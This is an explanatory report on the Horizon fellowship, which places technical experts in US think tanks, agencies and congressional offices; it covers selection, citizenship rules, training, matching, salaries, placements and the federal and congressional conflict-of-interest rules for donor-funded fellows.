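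Zwetsloot was describing Horizon's practice in 2023, but the second class, then at work, had applied in 2022 through Open Philanthropy's call. His team screened the applicants, so he was well placed to know how they were scored. But potential applicants had already read what the funder hoped for, and some who disagreed probably never applied. A program can therefore end up with fairly uniform views even if its graders are neutral.

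Since then, Horizon has dropped the alignment criterion and the funder's name from its calls for applications. University career offices such as Binghamton's have advertised the program to students who may never have heard of effective altruism. But Zwetsloot has led the program throughout, and it still concentrates on AI and biotechnology, the subjects Open Philanthropy chose.

Outsiders can check some of this, because the calls from different years are public and Open Philanthropy named all 15 members of the first class and their hosts. The hosts ranged from the Nuclear Threat Initiative to the Center for Democracy and Technology, which is best known for its work on digital rights. Zwetsloot told the Chronicle of Philanthropy in 2023 that fellows were working on subjects such as auditing AI tools for equity and technology infrastructure in Africa, which are not typical longtermist causes.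 But a fellow's subject also depends on the host, so it is weak evidence of what the fellow believes.

The fellows' own writing is better evidence. The Washington Examiner, in an article otherwise suspicious of Horizon, reports that some fellows have published essays criticizing apocalyptic arguments about AI and opposing heavy regulation. The essays show that Horizon accepts people with dissenting views, but not how many. An unnamed source close to the institute also told the paper that fellows hold a wide range of views on effective altruism.

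Outsiders cannot see the scoring guide, the graders' notes or the answers of applicants Horizon rejected. An anonymous survey of all applicants' views on AI risk, taken before grading, would help show whether Horizon selects for those views. If the people it chose worried about catastrophe much more than the people it rejected, that would be a sign of screening, deliberate or not. Until someone publishes such data, the fairest reading is that the program sought shared priorities in 2021, softened the requirement in 2022, and has shown no sign of a formal test of belief since.

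### Citizenship, work permits and clearances

Fellows need the right to work in the United States and must live in the Washington area. In 2021 Open Philanthropy said it could not sponsor visas. For the second round, it limited the program to US citizens, permanent residents and people in their first year of Optional Practical Training, which lets foreign students work for a time after graduating from an American university. That last group could apply only for think tank placements. The rule for 2027 is similar in effect. According to Rutgers University's advertisement for the fellowship, all fellows must be eligible to work in the country. Students can apply if they graduate by summer 2027 and can start a full-time job by August.

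In practice, a non-citizen's options depend heavily on the track. The organizers expected think tanks to be the easiest match. Congressional offices can legally take permanent residents and even some people on temporary visas, but individual offices can still prefer citizens. Executive branch offices are generally hesitant to take non-citizens. Many of their jobs require a security clearance, the government's permission to handle secret information, which non-citizens have great difficulty getting. Citizens can also be denied a clearance, since investigators look at foreign contacts, debts and drug use too.

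In 2021, Muehlhauser defended the focus on citizens. He said much of the program's value came from helping people into careers that included time in the US government, where many of the most important jobs require citizenship. The program was therefore mainly for citizens and people with a plausible path to citizenship. Green card holders who hoped to naturalize would not be at a disadvantage for roles they could legally take.

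The rules still exclude a lot of technical talent. Many AI researchers in the United States came from abroad as students and stayed on visas that tie them to one employer. They may know the technology better than other potential fellows, but they cannot leave a laboratory for a fellowship that won't sponsor them. Horizon offers visa sponsorship for its own staff jobs, so paperwork alone probably doesn't explain why it won't sponsor fellows. A foreign researcher could be useful during a year at a think tank, but would find most government careers closed afterward.

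### How selection goes wrong

A program can end up choosing fellows with similar views without intending to. According to its job notice for a talent director, Horizon keeps a database of hundreds of organizations and people it asks to suggest candidates, and it studies which sources produce the most promising ones. This is efficient, but if graders consider applicants promising because they resemble earlier fellows, each round will draw more heavily on the same circles. Outsiders would see fellows from the same few universities and employers recommending the same policies, and offices that disagree with those policies might stop hosting fellows.

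Poor office skills show up sooner. A fellow with an excellent publication record may write memos nobody finishes reading, argue with colleagues over points that don't matter, or resent drafting a letter that someone else will sign. The supervisor then stops inviting the fellow to meetings and does not ask for a second term. Renewal is only a rough signal, though, because an office that pays nothing for a mediocre fellow has little reason to end the placement. Supervisors' opinions are more useful, and surveying hiring managers is one of the duties of Horizon's program staff.

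Applicants who will later return to industry are the hardest to spot. Interviewers can ask about career plans, but every applicant knows which answer the interviewers want to hear. Past choices, such as taking a lower-paid job in public service, are probably a better guide.

Supporters and critics may disagree about whether going back to industry is a failure. In 2021 Open Philanthropy expected some fellows to find government a poor fit and go on to AI governance work at technology companies or effective altruist organizations, where their knowledge of policymaking would still be useful. Someone worried about corporate influence would see a move to a technology company as part of the revolving door between government and industry.

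That worry also applies to people who come from industry. One fellow went straight from OpenAI to the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was then proposing licenses for AI developers. Zwetsloot told the Chronicle of Philanthropy that former employees do not necessarily support the companies they leave, and that some are quite critical because of what they saw there. He said Horizon wants humble people who join the program to work in public service. If Horizon refused everyone from the large AI companies, it would lose many of the people who know the newest systems best.

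## Training fellows, matching them with offices and paying them

People who accept an offer from Horizon in late 2026 will not start a policy job until the following spring or summer. In the call that Binghamton University reposted, Horizon sets out this schedule:

- January to March 2027: part-time remote training, ending with a weekend in Washington.
- April and May: fellows and host organizations interview each other and agree on placements.
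- Spring or summer: full-time work begins.
- Six months later for junior fellows, or twelve for everyone else: the first term ends, and a second may follow.

In the first round, the fellow, the host and Open Philanthropy all had to agree to a second term. A fellow can also spend the second year somewhere else, for example by moving from a think tank to Congress.

Because the first stages are remote and part-time, nobody has to quit a job, leave a degree program or move to Washington before finding a host. The drawback is a wait of up to a year between applying and the first Horizon paycheck. Open Philanthropy planned a faster schedule for congressional fellows in the first class, with three weeks of full-time training in Washington in January 2022 and then three weeks to find an office. It paid them throughout, since they had to move before the training. A partner organization that Open Philanthropy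 did not name helped with the training. It may have been TechCongress, whose own fellows have a three-week orientation in January. For 2027, all three tracks follow the same process.

### Ten weeks of part-time training

Open Philanthropy gave the most detailed account of the training in 2021. Fellows bound for think tanks and agencies would spend about 7 hours a week for eight weeks on readings, virtual talks and interactive sessions. At the same pace, today's ten-week course would take about 70 hours, or less than two weeks of full-time work. The weekend in Washington would be additional.

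The course teaches how the federal government works, who the main players are, how to analyze a policy and how to write for policymakers. Guest speakers with long experience in Washington give advice. During the final weekend, fellows meet dozens of people who work on emerging technology, some of whom may know of a suitable office.

Memo writing matters because fellows will need it almost immediately. Jarom Gordon, a Horizon employee and former congressional intern, calls memos "the closest thing to a universal currency in policy" in *Launchpad*, a Horizon Institute for Public Service newsletter. Gordon writes that nearly every policy employer wants applicants to show they can explain a complex issue clearly and present options. A good practice memo could therefore help a fellow win a placement.

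Technologists may have more trouble with how laws work in practice. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, told Zwetsloot in the same newsletter that engineers often treat laws like computer code that will run exactly as written. When he warns newcomers from the AI community that a state attorney general might read their definition of AI differently, they ask why anyone would, and he answers that the attorney general has different motives.

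Zwetsloot had a similar story from OpenAI in 2018, where he asked a group of engineers and scientists what should happen if an autonomous weapon attacked the wrong target. One of them suggested that the United States and China sign a contract requiring whichever country sank an aircraft carrier by mistake to pay $5 billion and move on.

Chilson thinks Horizon helps with this problem, though he was speaking to its co-founder in Horizon's own newsletter. He also said that nobody has a great curriculum for translating between technology and politics, and that some of the skill comes only with experience.

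The experience of TechCongress fellows supports that last point. David Shorr interviewed ten current and former fellows and seven of their supervisors for *TechCongress and Public Interest Technology* (2018), an evaluation written for the program. One fellow said the office did no deliberate teaching because everyone was swamped. At first this fellow "probably created more work for them", since colleagues had to fix the fellow's work. But fellows and supervisors described newcomers taking on real responsibility within a month or two. One supervisor said that anything a fellow could learn beforehand or in the first month would make the year dramatically better.

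This sample is small and friendly, and Shorr writes that the project did not probe for weaknesses as an ordinary evaluation would. Still, it suggests that a course like Horizon's can teach the vocabulary, the institutions and the format of a memo before a fellow arrives. The fellow will probably have to learn on the job what a particular boss wants and what is politically possible.

Horizon does not appear to publish its syllabus. Ogar (2025), in *Horizon Fellowship 2026 (Fully-funded)*, reports that the call for the 2026 cohort listed "AI and biosecurity policy debates" as part of the training. The 2027 call omits that phrase, although Horizon may have changed only the description. The choice of readings and speakers matters most in debates about AI. A course that assigned only authors who fear catastrophe would influence fellows even if no instructor recommended a policy. Zwetsloot told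 the Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon does not "impart policy positions on fellows". People who worry about the program's influence could check this more easily if Horizon published the reading list and the names of the speakers.

### How fellows and hosts choose each other

Training comes before matching partly because newcomers don't know where to apply. A biologist who wants to work on pandemics may have heard of the Department of Health and Human Services but not of the small office inside it that needs a biologist. In 2021, one of the training's three stated aims was to help people identify promising hosts. The American Political Science Association goes further in its congressional fellowship. Its fellows agree not to look for an office until they have completed a training session on how to find one, according to the association's *Congressional Fellowship Placements*.

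Matching at Horizon then works roughly like a supported job search. Under the procedure Open Philanthropy described in 2021, a fellow first discusses skills and interests with the program's staff, who suggest possible hosts. The staff introduce the fellow to the hosts' current or former employees for informal conversations. The fellow draws up a shortlist, gets comments on application materials and practices for interviews, and the staff introduce the fellow to hiring managers. Horizon still offers introductions, feedback and interview preparation. The host decides whether to make an offer, and the fellow decides whether to accept it. According to Horizon, most fellows receive more than one offer.

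TechCongress' method is quicker and more open. It emails House and Senate offices the names, biographies and contact details of the whole class, and interested offices get in touch, according to TechCongress' *How to host a fellow*. Placement takes about two and a half weeks. An office can interview as many fellows as it likes and make offers without TechCongress' approval, but only one offer at a time.

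Horizon's more individual approach should help people with unusual expertise, but it also gives its staff more influence. Staff cannot make an office take anyone, and fellows choose which hosts to pursue, but a newcomer with few contacts will pay attention to the offices that staff suggest. A January 2026 job notice from the Horizon Institute for Public Service lists "helping identify good matches" among the duties. The best evidence of whether Horizon steers fellows toward friendly offices would be a list of the introductions it made, including those that did not lead to placements.

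Staying neutral also has a drawback. Some of the TechCongress fellows Shorr interviewed ended up in dysfunctional offices, including one where colleagues competed to do impressive work that the boss would get credit for. Fellows urged the program's staff to give very direct advice about placements and not to worry about keeping their distance.

### What a free worker does to a host's incentives

A host that pays nothing for a fellow has little reason to be strict about hiring one. An office with money for one new employee has to decide whether a technologist would be more useful than, say, a press secretary, but to take a fellow it only has to decide whether the help is worth a desk and a supervisor's time.

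This can be good for both sides, because an office can try a technical person with no policy experience while someone else pays. TechCongress hopes that offices will then see the value of technical staff and start paying for them.

An office might prefer a series of free fellows to a permanent employee. TechCongress tries to prevent this by not allowing its fellows to serve in the same office in consecutive years. It bases this policy on ethics rules that fellows should not replace the work of a full-time employee. Congressional rules also bar the office from adding to a fellow's stipend. Horizon does not mention a similar gap between fellows in its 2027 call. A new program could easily copy the TechCongress rule, although it would sometimes have to turn away a good host.

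Supervising a fellow takes time, especially in the first weeks, which gives hosts some reason to be choosy. An office's interest in hosting also seems to depend on which committees the member of Congress sits on. In seven of the ten cases Shorr examined, people cited those committees as the main reason for hosting a fellow.

### From 100% to "nearly 100%"

In 2021, Open Philanthropy gave people on the think tank and executive branch tracks two months after training to find a host, and anyone who failed would leave the program. It expected this to be rare, because TechCongress had received seven placement offers for each fellow in 2020, and 100 offices had been interested in 30 congressional fellows from AAAS in 2019. Horizon's 2027 call does not repeat this rule, but Horizon pays a salary only once a placement begins. A fellow who found no host would therefore have spent ten weeks training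 and part of the spring interviewing without a salary from Horizon, probably while keeping another job.

In its call for the 2024 cohort, reproduced in the forum post *Want to work on US emerging tech policy?*, Horizon reported a "100% success rate" in placing its first two classes, of 15 and 20 fellows. It repeated the 100% figure in its call for the 2026 cohort, in the summer of 2025, and in the January 2026 job notice. In its call for the 2027 cohort, in the summer of 2026, it gave the figure as "nearly 100%".

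Between those last two dates, Horizon had to match the 35 fellows of the 2026 class. Horizon gives no reason for the small change, but the simplest explanation is that one or two of these fellows found no host or withdrew. If one went unmatched, the rate would be 97% for the class and about 99% for everyone since 2022.

The earlier figure of 100% may also have been less informative than it seemed, because under the 2021 rules people officially became fellows only after they had found a host, so every fellow had a placement by definition. Horizon now calls everyone who starts the training a fellow, which makes its rate more informative, but it does not say how it counts people who drop out before matching begins.

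Even a perfect placement rate is weak evidence that a program has chosen or trained people well, because hosts get the fellows for free. Open Philanthropy's partner for congressional training had also placed all of the dozens of people it had trained. A more useful measure would be how many fellows got an offer from one of their first choices.

### What fellows earn

Horizon pays fellows at the same level the same base salary, whatever their track. The table combines the salaries that Zwetsloot gave the Chronicle in 2023 with those in the calls for the 2026 and 2027 cohorts.

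| | 2023 | 2026 cohort | 2027 cohort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior fellow, base salary per year | $70,000 | $75,000 | $78,000 |
| Fellow, base salary per year | $105,000 | $113,000 | $130,000 |
| Senior fellow, base salary per year | Did not exist | Did not exist | $190,000 or more |
| Stipend for health care or benefits | Yes, amount not given | $15,000 | $17,000 |
| Professional development | Yes, amount not given | $3,000 | $3,000 |
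| Moving to Washington, if needed | Not mentioned | Up to $3,000 | Up to $3,000 |

These are annual rates, so a junior fellow who stays for only one six-month term earns $39,000 in salary. The benefits stipend partly replaces the health insurance and retirement contributions that a permanent employee usually gets.

Regular fellows received by far the largest raise for 2027, 15%, compared with 4% for junior fellows. Their new salary is close to that of experienced government staff. In Washington, grade 13 of the General Schedule, the main federal pay scale, starts at a little over $120,000. According to the Congressional Research Service, the median professional on a House committee earned about as much as a regular fellow will. But a fellow in a member's office may earn over 60% more than the median legislative assistant, who made $80,110.

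AI companies pay much more than the fellowship does. Zwetsloot said in 2023 that fellows' salaries were not "anywhere close" to what they could make in the private sector, and a raise of $17,000 will not have closed that gap for an engineer at a leading company.

A regular fellow in the 2027 cohort costs $150,000 a year in salary, benefits and professional development, before moving expenses. A class of 35 regular fellows would cost $5.25 million for one year, about as much as Horizon's total spending in 2024. At the previous year's rates, the same class would have cost about $4.6 million. The difference would pay for four more fellows. But staff capacity limits the program more than money does, so the increase may not have reduced the number of fellows.

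### Whether a fellowship can pay too much

In 2023, Zwetsloot warned against paying fellows so much that they would later refuse a government salary. He also rejected the idea that the government cannot recruit technical people, because many of them want to contribute. A fellowship should therefore pay enough that salary is not a reason to turn it down, but not much more.

The size of the pay cut after the fellowship is a reasonable test of that argument. A fellow who became a legislative assistant at the median salary would take a 29% cut from the 2026 fellowship salary, or a 38% cut from the 2027 one. A fellow who moved to a typical committee job, or to a federal job at grade 13, would lose little or nothing. The raise therefore weakens the argument mainly for people who want to stay in a member's personal office.

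The fellow's previous salary also matters. An engineer who leaves an AI company has already taken a large pay cut, which is fairly good evidence of commitment whether the fellowship pays $113,000 or $130,000. For a recent PhD on a university salary, $130,000 may be a big raise, and the job after the fellowship could feel like a step down. Paying less would discourage some of the people Zwetsloot worried about, but it would also exclude good candidates with children, debts or an expensive lease.

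The senior level fits the argument less well. Its salary starts at $190,000, while the General Schedule maximum in Washington is just under $200,000. A senior fellow who wanted to stay in government would need one of the best-paid jobs in the civil service or have to take a pay cut. Horizon may accept that in exchange for a year of senior advice to an agency, as it may with the AI Rapid Response Fellowship.

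Horizon could reduce the later pay cut by matching each fellow's salary to the host's pay scale, but fellows would then have a financial reason to avoid congressional offices. Paying the same on every track lets them choose a host without thinking about money, at least until the fellowship ends. The first regular and senior fellows on the new salaries will finish their initial terms in mid-2028, when Horizon will begin to see how many of them accept a government salary.

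## Where fellows are placed and what they do there

Two-thirds of the first class of fellows went to think tanks. Open Philanthropy published the names, backgrounds and host organizations of all 15 in the summer of 2022, as they were starting work.

| Host organization | Track | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| Brookings Institution | Think tank | Joseph Keller (AI), Siddarth Srinivasan (AI) |
| Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | Think tank | Matt O'Shaughnessy (AI), Hadrien Pouget (AI, junior) |
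| Center for Health Security | Think tank | Aurelia Attal-Juncqua (biosecurity), Jassi Pannu (biosecurity) |
| Center for Democracy and Technology | Think tank | Michael Yang (AI, junior) |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology | Think tank | Krystal Jackson (AI, junior) |
| Center for Strategic and International Studies | Think tank | Di Cooke (AI) |
| Nuclear Threat Initiative | Think tank | Shayna Korol (biosecurity, junior) |
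| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency | Executive branch | Lisa Einstein (AI) |
| Department of Health and Human Services | Executive branch | Katarina Watney (biosecurity) |
| Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy | Executive branch | Jess Rogers (biosecurity) |
| Senate Commerce Subcommittee on Space and Science | Congress | Julia Pan (AI) |
| Office of Senator Martin Heinrich | Congress | Max Katz (AI) |

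Ten fellows worked on AI and five on biosecurity. Both congressional fellows were AI specialists, and two of the three agency fellows worked on biosecurity.

### Why so many went to think tanks

This is partly because junior fellows are allowed to work only at think tanks, and four of the ten think tank fellows were junior. But the other 11 fellows in the class had enough experience for any track, and six of them also chose think tanks. Without the junior fellows, the think tank share would fall only from 67% to 55%.

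Citizenship probably mattered too, since Open Philanthropy expected think tanks to be the easiest match for non-citizens. Several of the think tank fellows had studied in Britain or Australia, but that does not show their citizenship, so it is impossible to say how many of the ten had no realistic alternative.

Think tanks are also more flexible about a fellow's other commitments. A congressional office preparing for a hearing can't easily wait for a fellow to finish other work. Cooke and Srinivasan were finishing doctorates when they started, Attal-Juncqua was a part-time doctoral student, and Pannu was a resident physician at Stanford who still saw patients. According to their biographies, none of the five fellows in government had a comparable commitment.

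Finally, agencies can be slow to bring people in, particularly for jobs that require a security clearance. Two of the three agency fellows in 2022 had already worked in national security. Rogers, a lawyer specializing in nonproliferation, had worked at the State Department and a national laboratory. Watney had worked on biological and chemical threats as a contractor for the Defense and State Departments. The third, Einstein, came from a master's program.

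The first class had a lot of policy experience for a program meant to bring in outsiders. At least seven of the 15 had already worked for a federal agency, a government contractor or an organization that advises policymakers. Keller had been an AAAS fellow at the National Science Foundation and then handled relations with Congress for the American Psychological Association. Jackson returned to the CSET project where she had held an earlier fellowship. Open Philanthropy wrote in its call for the next class that it expected most fellows to have no policy experience. Katz, who came from the chipmaker Nvidia, and O'Shaughnessy, who had just finished a doctorate in machine learning, were closer to the technical experts who Zwetsloot complained could not get into policy.

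### The classes since 2022

Horizon's calls for applicants do not give a split by track for the later classes, but they do allow a rough count of fellows.

| Class | Number of fellows | Placements |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 15 | 10 in think tanks, 3 in agencies, 2 in Congress |
| 2023 | 20 | No published split |
| 2024 and 2025 together | About 50 (estimate) | No published split |
| 2026 | 35 | No published split |

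In its call for the 2026 class, the Horizon Institute for Public Service counted more than 85 fellows and alumni. The first two classes account for 35 of them, which leaves an estimated 50 for 2024 and 2025, or roughly 25 a year. Adding the 2026 class brings the total to around 120, which is consistent with the "100+" in the latest call.

The program's presence in Congress grew quickly after the first year. By October 2023, Horizon fellows were working for at least four senators and for the House Science Committee, according to *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. The senators were Democrats Heinrich and Richard Blumenthal and Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, relied on Heinrich, Rounds and Young for his work on AI legislation. These offices were unusually influential for a program in its second year, and critics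 saw a conflict of interest in the placements.

Not all of these fellows worked on AI bills. Young's fellow specialized in biosecurity and had little to do with AI policy, according to the senator's spokesperson. The fellow mostly helped Young with his duties on the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, a temporary body that advised Congress. Horizon later listed the commission among the places where its former fellows had found jobs.

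The Washington Examiner reported that by late 2025, Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. This split is good evidence that the program is not a recruiting channel for one party, but weaker evidence that it prefers Republicans, because 15 coin flips would produce a split at least this uneven about 60% of the time. TechCongress aims to place equal numbers of fellows with each party.

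The same figures suggest that the congressional track is small. Fifteen placements would be less than a fifth of the 85 or more people in the program by then. The true share may be higher, because the newspaper may not have counted fellows who worked for committees. In the first class, the share was 13%.

### Fellows in federal agencies

Lisa Einstein is the clearest example of a fellow whose placement led to a senior government job. She studied physics and dance at Princeton, danced professionally, and taught physics in Guinea as a Peace Corps volunteer. At Stanford she earned master's degrees in computer science and international policy and led a research team on technology and geopolitics for H.R. McMaster, a former national security adviser. The fellowship then placed her at the Department of Homeland Security's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect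 government networks and critical infrastructure. CISA later made her its senior adviser for AI and, in August 2024, its first chief AI officer.

She went from fellow to the agency's top AI post in about two years. Timing helped, since ChatGPT came out a few months after she arrived and agencies suddenly needed people who understood systems like it. Her background was strong enough that she might have entered government without the program.

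Another fellow from the first class did work that had little to do with emerging technology. Zwetsloot told the Chronicle of Philanthropy that one fellow helped run a program of free COVID tests and masks at the Department of Health and Human Services. He said the fellow filled a critical role in a new office that might otherwise have had trouble finding staff. He did not name the fellow, but Watney is the most likely candidate because she was the only member of the class at that department, where she worked in the office that coordinated the pandemic response.

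Watney's earlier jobs would have prepared her well for sending tests and masks to the public, which is mostly a matter of logistics, contracts and coordination between offices. She had managed projects as a government contractor, then planned and ran training on reducing nuclear threats at CRDF Global, a nonprofit. A biosecurity fellow who does this work learns from the inside how a health emergency response works, which could be more useful in the next pandemic than a year of writing reports about one. However, Zwetsloot chose this example when asked for highlights, and he did not say how the program would have fared without the fellow.

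One fellow, a data scientist, worked at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that administers many US export controls. These controls restrict which technologies companies can sell abroad, and the most contested ones cover advanced AI chips bound for China. According to Horizon's profile of the fellow, quoted in the Washington Examiner, the fellow studied whether such controls could reduce "converged AI and bio risks", the dangers that arise when AI makes biological weapons easier to develop. The fellow afterward received an offer to continue working in government.

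This placement seems close to the program's original purpose. The bureau's staff have to decide which products are dangerous enough to restrict, and few people understand both data science and biological risk. This kind of placement also worries critics, because many effective altruists support export controls.

### Fellows in Congress

Max Katz had a doctorate in physics and worked at Nvidia, where he helped the Department of Energy use its supercomputers for research. In Heinrich's office he covered technology and energy and supported the Senate AI Caucus. The combination suited a senator from New Mexico, which has two of the department's large laboratories.

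Fellows in such offices can attend meetings that most junior staff never do. Two fellows, from the offices of Heinrich and Rounds, attended a closed Senate forum on AI in September 2023, along with the heads of the largest technology companies. Heinrich's spokesperson told Politico that the senator makes the policy decisions and that the fellow always works under senior aides.

The Senate Commerce Committee's AI fellow worked mainly on policy related to the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes chip factories and authorizes spending on research, including on AI. By October 2023 the committee had hired the fellow full-time. An aide described the work to Politico without naming the fellow, who was probably Julia Pan, the only person from the 2022 class on that committee.

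Pan had been a paralegal at the Federal Trade Commission and had helped technology startups sell to the government. Her listed degree is a bachelor's in cognitive science, so she lacked the graduate degree that Open Philanthropy preferred for congressional fellows. If she was the person the committee hired, her case supports the organizers' view that fit for policy work matters more than credentials. It also suggests that the committee valued knowledge of federal purchasing in an AI expert. Much of the work on a large spending law happens after it passes, when staff check how agencies are using the money, and someone who understands purchasing can be as useful there as an engineer.

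Another fellow worked for the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which handles export control legislation. In its profile of her, Horizon describes her work as "supporting export controls", which could mean that she argued for stricter controls or only that she helped the committee oversee the existing ones. She too received an offer to stay in government.

### Fellows in think tanks

Matt O'Shaughnessy and Hadrien Pouget both joined Carnegie's program on technology and international affairs in 2022. During his doctorate at Georgia Tech, O'Shaughnessy had developed mathematical tools for understanding complex systems. Pouget, a junior fellow, had a master's degree in computer science from Oxford and had published several papers on machine learning.

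Within a year both were writing about European regulation. O'Shaughnessy and a Carnegie colleague, Matt Sheehan, compared the European Union's plan for one broad AI law with China's narrower rules for particular uses, such as recommendation algorithms. Pouget wrote about a practical weakness in the EU's plan. Companies were supposed to follow technical standards to show that they complied, but nobody had written them yet, and researchers did not know how to test for some of the qualities the law required.

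These articles made good use of technical training. Someone who has tried to measure whether a machine learning system is reliable will quickly notice that a law requiring reliability needs a way to test for it. But a published article is a much less direct result than a job with a committee or a program that delivers masks.

Other think tank fellows worked on different subjects. Michael Yang, who had studied algorithmic fairness and worked on ethical AI at the software company Salesforce, joined a project on equity in civic technology at the Center for Democracy and Technology. Keller went to the foreign policy program at Brookings and Srinivasan to its economics program. Another fellow in the first two classes studied biotechnology research in Russia.

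Fellows get some continuing support from the program wherever they work. In its plan for the second class, Open Philanthropy promised individual mentoring, career advice and regular meetings with other fellows and senior policy figures. Zwetsloot described Horizon's role during placements more modestly, saying it catches up with fellows occasionally and helps them find permanent jobs.

### Moving to a second host

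Brian O'Neil worked at several biotech startups before taking a master's degree at Georgetown in biological threats and infectious diseases, which he finished in 2025. Georgetown University's *Horizon Fellow Brian O'Neil ('25) Enters the Policy World* announced that he would begin his fellowship in June at the Council on Strategic Risks, a security think tank, and then move to the executive branch.

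This order lets the fellow start earning a salary and learning about policy while an agency deals with paperwork, possibly including a clearance. A year at a think tank also gives someone from industry a few publications and contacts, so hiring them is less risky for the agency. Junior fellows cannot start in government, so for them a think tank may be the most natural route into it.

Moving from government to a think tank suits people who have seen a problem up close and want time to write about it. A former congressional fellow knows which proposals staff will read. A think tank may also suit someone whose office closes or loses interest in the subject.

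However, a fellow who splits the fellowship between hosts has to settle in twice. The TechCongress evaluation found that congressional fellows need a month or two before they can take on real responsibility. The first host also loses the fellow just as the fellow becomes most useful. For an office that wants a permanent technologist, two years with the same person is probably a better trial than one.

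Horizon does not appear to publish how many fellows switch, a choice that affects both its budget and its results. In 2023, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson could not give a total for its spending on fellows, partly because the amount depended on how many fellows and hosts wanted a second year.

### After the change of administration in 2025

President Trump froze federal civilian hiring on the day he took office in January 2025 and extended the freeze until October. The administration then replaced it with tight controls on filling vacancies. Agencies also lost staff that year.

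The effect on fellows was probably mixed. An agency that cannot hire has more reason to want a worker whose salary someone else pays. But a fellow needs a supervisor with enough time, and after a year needs a job opening to stay in government. A hiring freeze therefore does more damage to Horizon's plan for fellows to become permanent public servants than to the placements. It was hardest on people who finished their fellowships in 2025, because they were looking for government jobs when agencies were least able to offer them.

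Horizon's lists of example hosts changed too:

- In 2024, in *Applications are now open for the 2025 Horizon Fellowship cohort*, Horizon named the Department of Defense, the White House, the Department of Commerce, Senate committees and House personal offices.
- In 2025, in the call that the Horizon Institute for Public Service issued for the 2026 class, it named the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security, Senate and House committees, and CSET.
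- In 2026, in the call reposted by Binghamton University, it named the Departments of Commerce and State, the Defense Department's research agency DARPA, the Senate Commerce Committee, the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, Carnegie and the Foundation for American Innovation.

These lists show past placements chosen to attract applicants, so an office missing from one may still take fellows. Homeland Security's absence in 2026 could reflect trouble there or just an editor's preference. Still, the newest list would appeal more to an applicant interested in competition with China, and it is the only one of the three to name the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank.

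Horizon has built other ties on the right. The Heritage Foundation, one of the best-known conservative think tanks, has taken at least one fellow, according to the Washington Examiner. At Horizon's workshop with the Foundation for American Innovation, participants also meet officials from the administration. A program that promises to help whoever governs needs contacts in both parties, though a skeptic might call these ties opportunistic. A fellow who hopes to work for a Republican administration will learn more about its thinking at these think tanks than at most of the 2022 hosts.

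Demand from agencies was strong again by mid-2026, at least for AI security, and Horizon started the AI Rapid Response Fellowship to meet it. According to Ogar, the posts cover fields including cybersecurity, biosecurity and China policy. Most are in Washington, but a few fellows may work remotely or in another city where the agency has an office, such as San Francisco. That is useful to AI engineers, many of whom live in San Francisco. Some of these fellows may do the work of agency staff who have left.

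### How elections affect fellows in Congress

The majority party hires most committee staff. In October 2026, Irwin wrote that if Republicans lost the House, as expected, Democrats would choose most of the few AI experts who work there. Two days after the November election, Dille (2026) reported in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* that Democrats would take the majority in January.

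Fellows already on Republican committee staffs could therefore find themselves in the minority halfway through a term, around six months in for those whose first term runs from summer 2026 to summer 2027. They cost the committee nothing and may be able to stay, but a minority staff has fewer permanent jobs and less control over which bills move forward. Fellows on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party could also lose their committee, which continues only if the new House renews it.

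The 2027 class has better timing because its members will look for hosts in April and May, after the new committee chairs have had several months to hire staff and set priorities. Fellows who join a committee that summer can finish a full year before the next election, and will face another possible change of majority only if they stay a second year.

A change in majority affects personal offices less, since members who win reelection usually keep the same staff. These offices may also want more help after their party loses its majority. A Republican who has relied on briefings from Republican committee staff will have fewer committee staff to ask from January. Representative Nathaniel Moran's decision to recruit an AI fellow for his own office would solve that problem for him, and Irwin reports that other members are expected to recruit fellows too.

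## Handling conflicts of interest when donors pay government staff

A fellow in a Senate office may help write rules for an industry that the fellow's funder invests in or has strong opinions about. Federal law sets the terms for agencies that take donor-funded fellows, while the House and the Senate each have their own ethics rules. Think tanks are private, so they can set their own terms for accepting a fellow.

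### What the law allows in federal agencies

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets federal agencies borrow employees from state and local governments, universities and some nonprofits. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, explains the terms in *Intergovernment Personnel Act*. The agency and the home employer negotiate who pays, and the agency may pay all, some or none of the cost. An assignment can last two years and may be extended for two more.

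A nonprofit qualifies under the regulations in eCFR's *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* only if one of its principal functions is offering advice, research, education or similar services to governments or to universities concerned with public management. The agency checks this using the nonprofit's founding documents and tax status.

Federal conflict-of-interest law bars borrowed workers from working on a matter in which they, their immediate family or an organization they are connected with has a financial interest. Horizon has no AI products to sell, so this rule would rarely keep its fellows from working on AI policy. OPM does not mention the investments of people who donate to the home organization.

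Horizon's fellowship doesn't fit well with some of OPM's other guidance. A borrowed worker must have spent at least 90 days in a career position with the home employer, but Horizon starts paying fellows only when their placements begin. OPM also tells agencies that they "should not offer permanent appointments" to borrowed workers, and that the program is not a way to change careers. But Horizon's fellowship exists to help people change careers, and its fellow at the Bureau of Industry and Security received an offer to stay in government.

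Agencies may take Horizon's fellows under some other legal authority, or another organization may act as the formal employer. Horizon's "fellowship grant" to the Federation of American Scientists would fit the second explanation. The federation pays for technology staff at the White House and federal agencies, according to *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023). Horizon does not appear to publish its agreements with agencies, so this is a guess. Anyone starting a similar program should settle the question with an agency's ethics lawyers before promising applicants a government placement.

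### Congress has its own rules

The 1970 Act does not support the claim that it also lets nonprofits pay fellows on Capitol Hill. Politico made that claim in its October 2023 investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, and the Washington Examiner made it two years later. The definition of a federal agency in govinfo's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees* covers executive agencies, military departments, courts and several bodies that serve Congress, such as the Library of Congress and the Congressional Budget Office. It does not list the House, the Senate, or the offices of their members and committees. OPM may add "similar agencies" of the legislative branch, but the current regulations add none, and a senator's office has little in common with a listed body such as the Botanic Garden.

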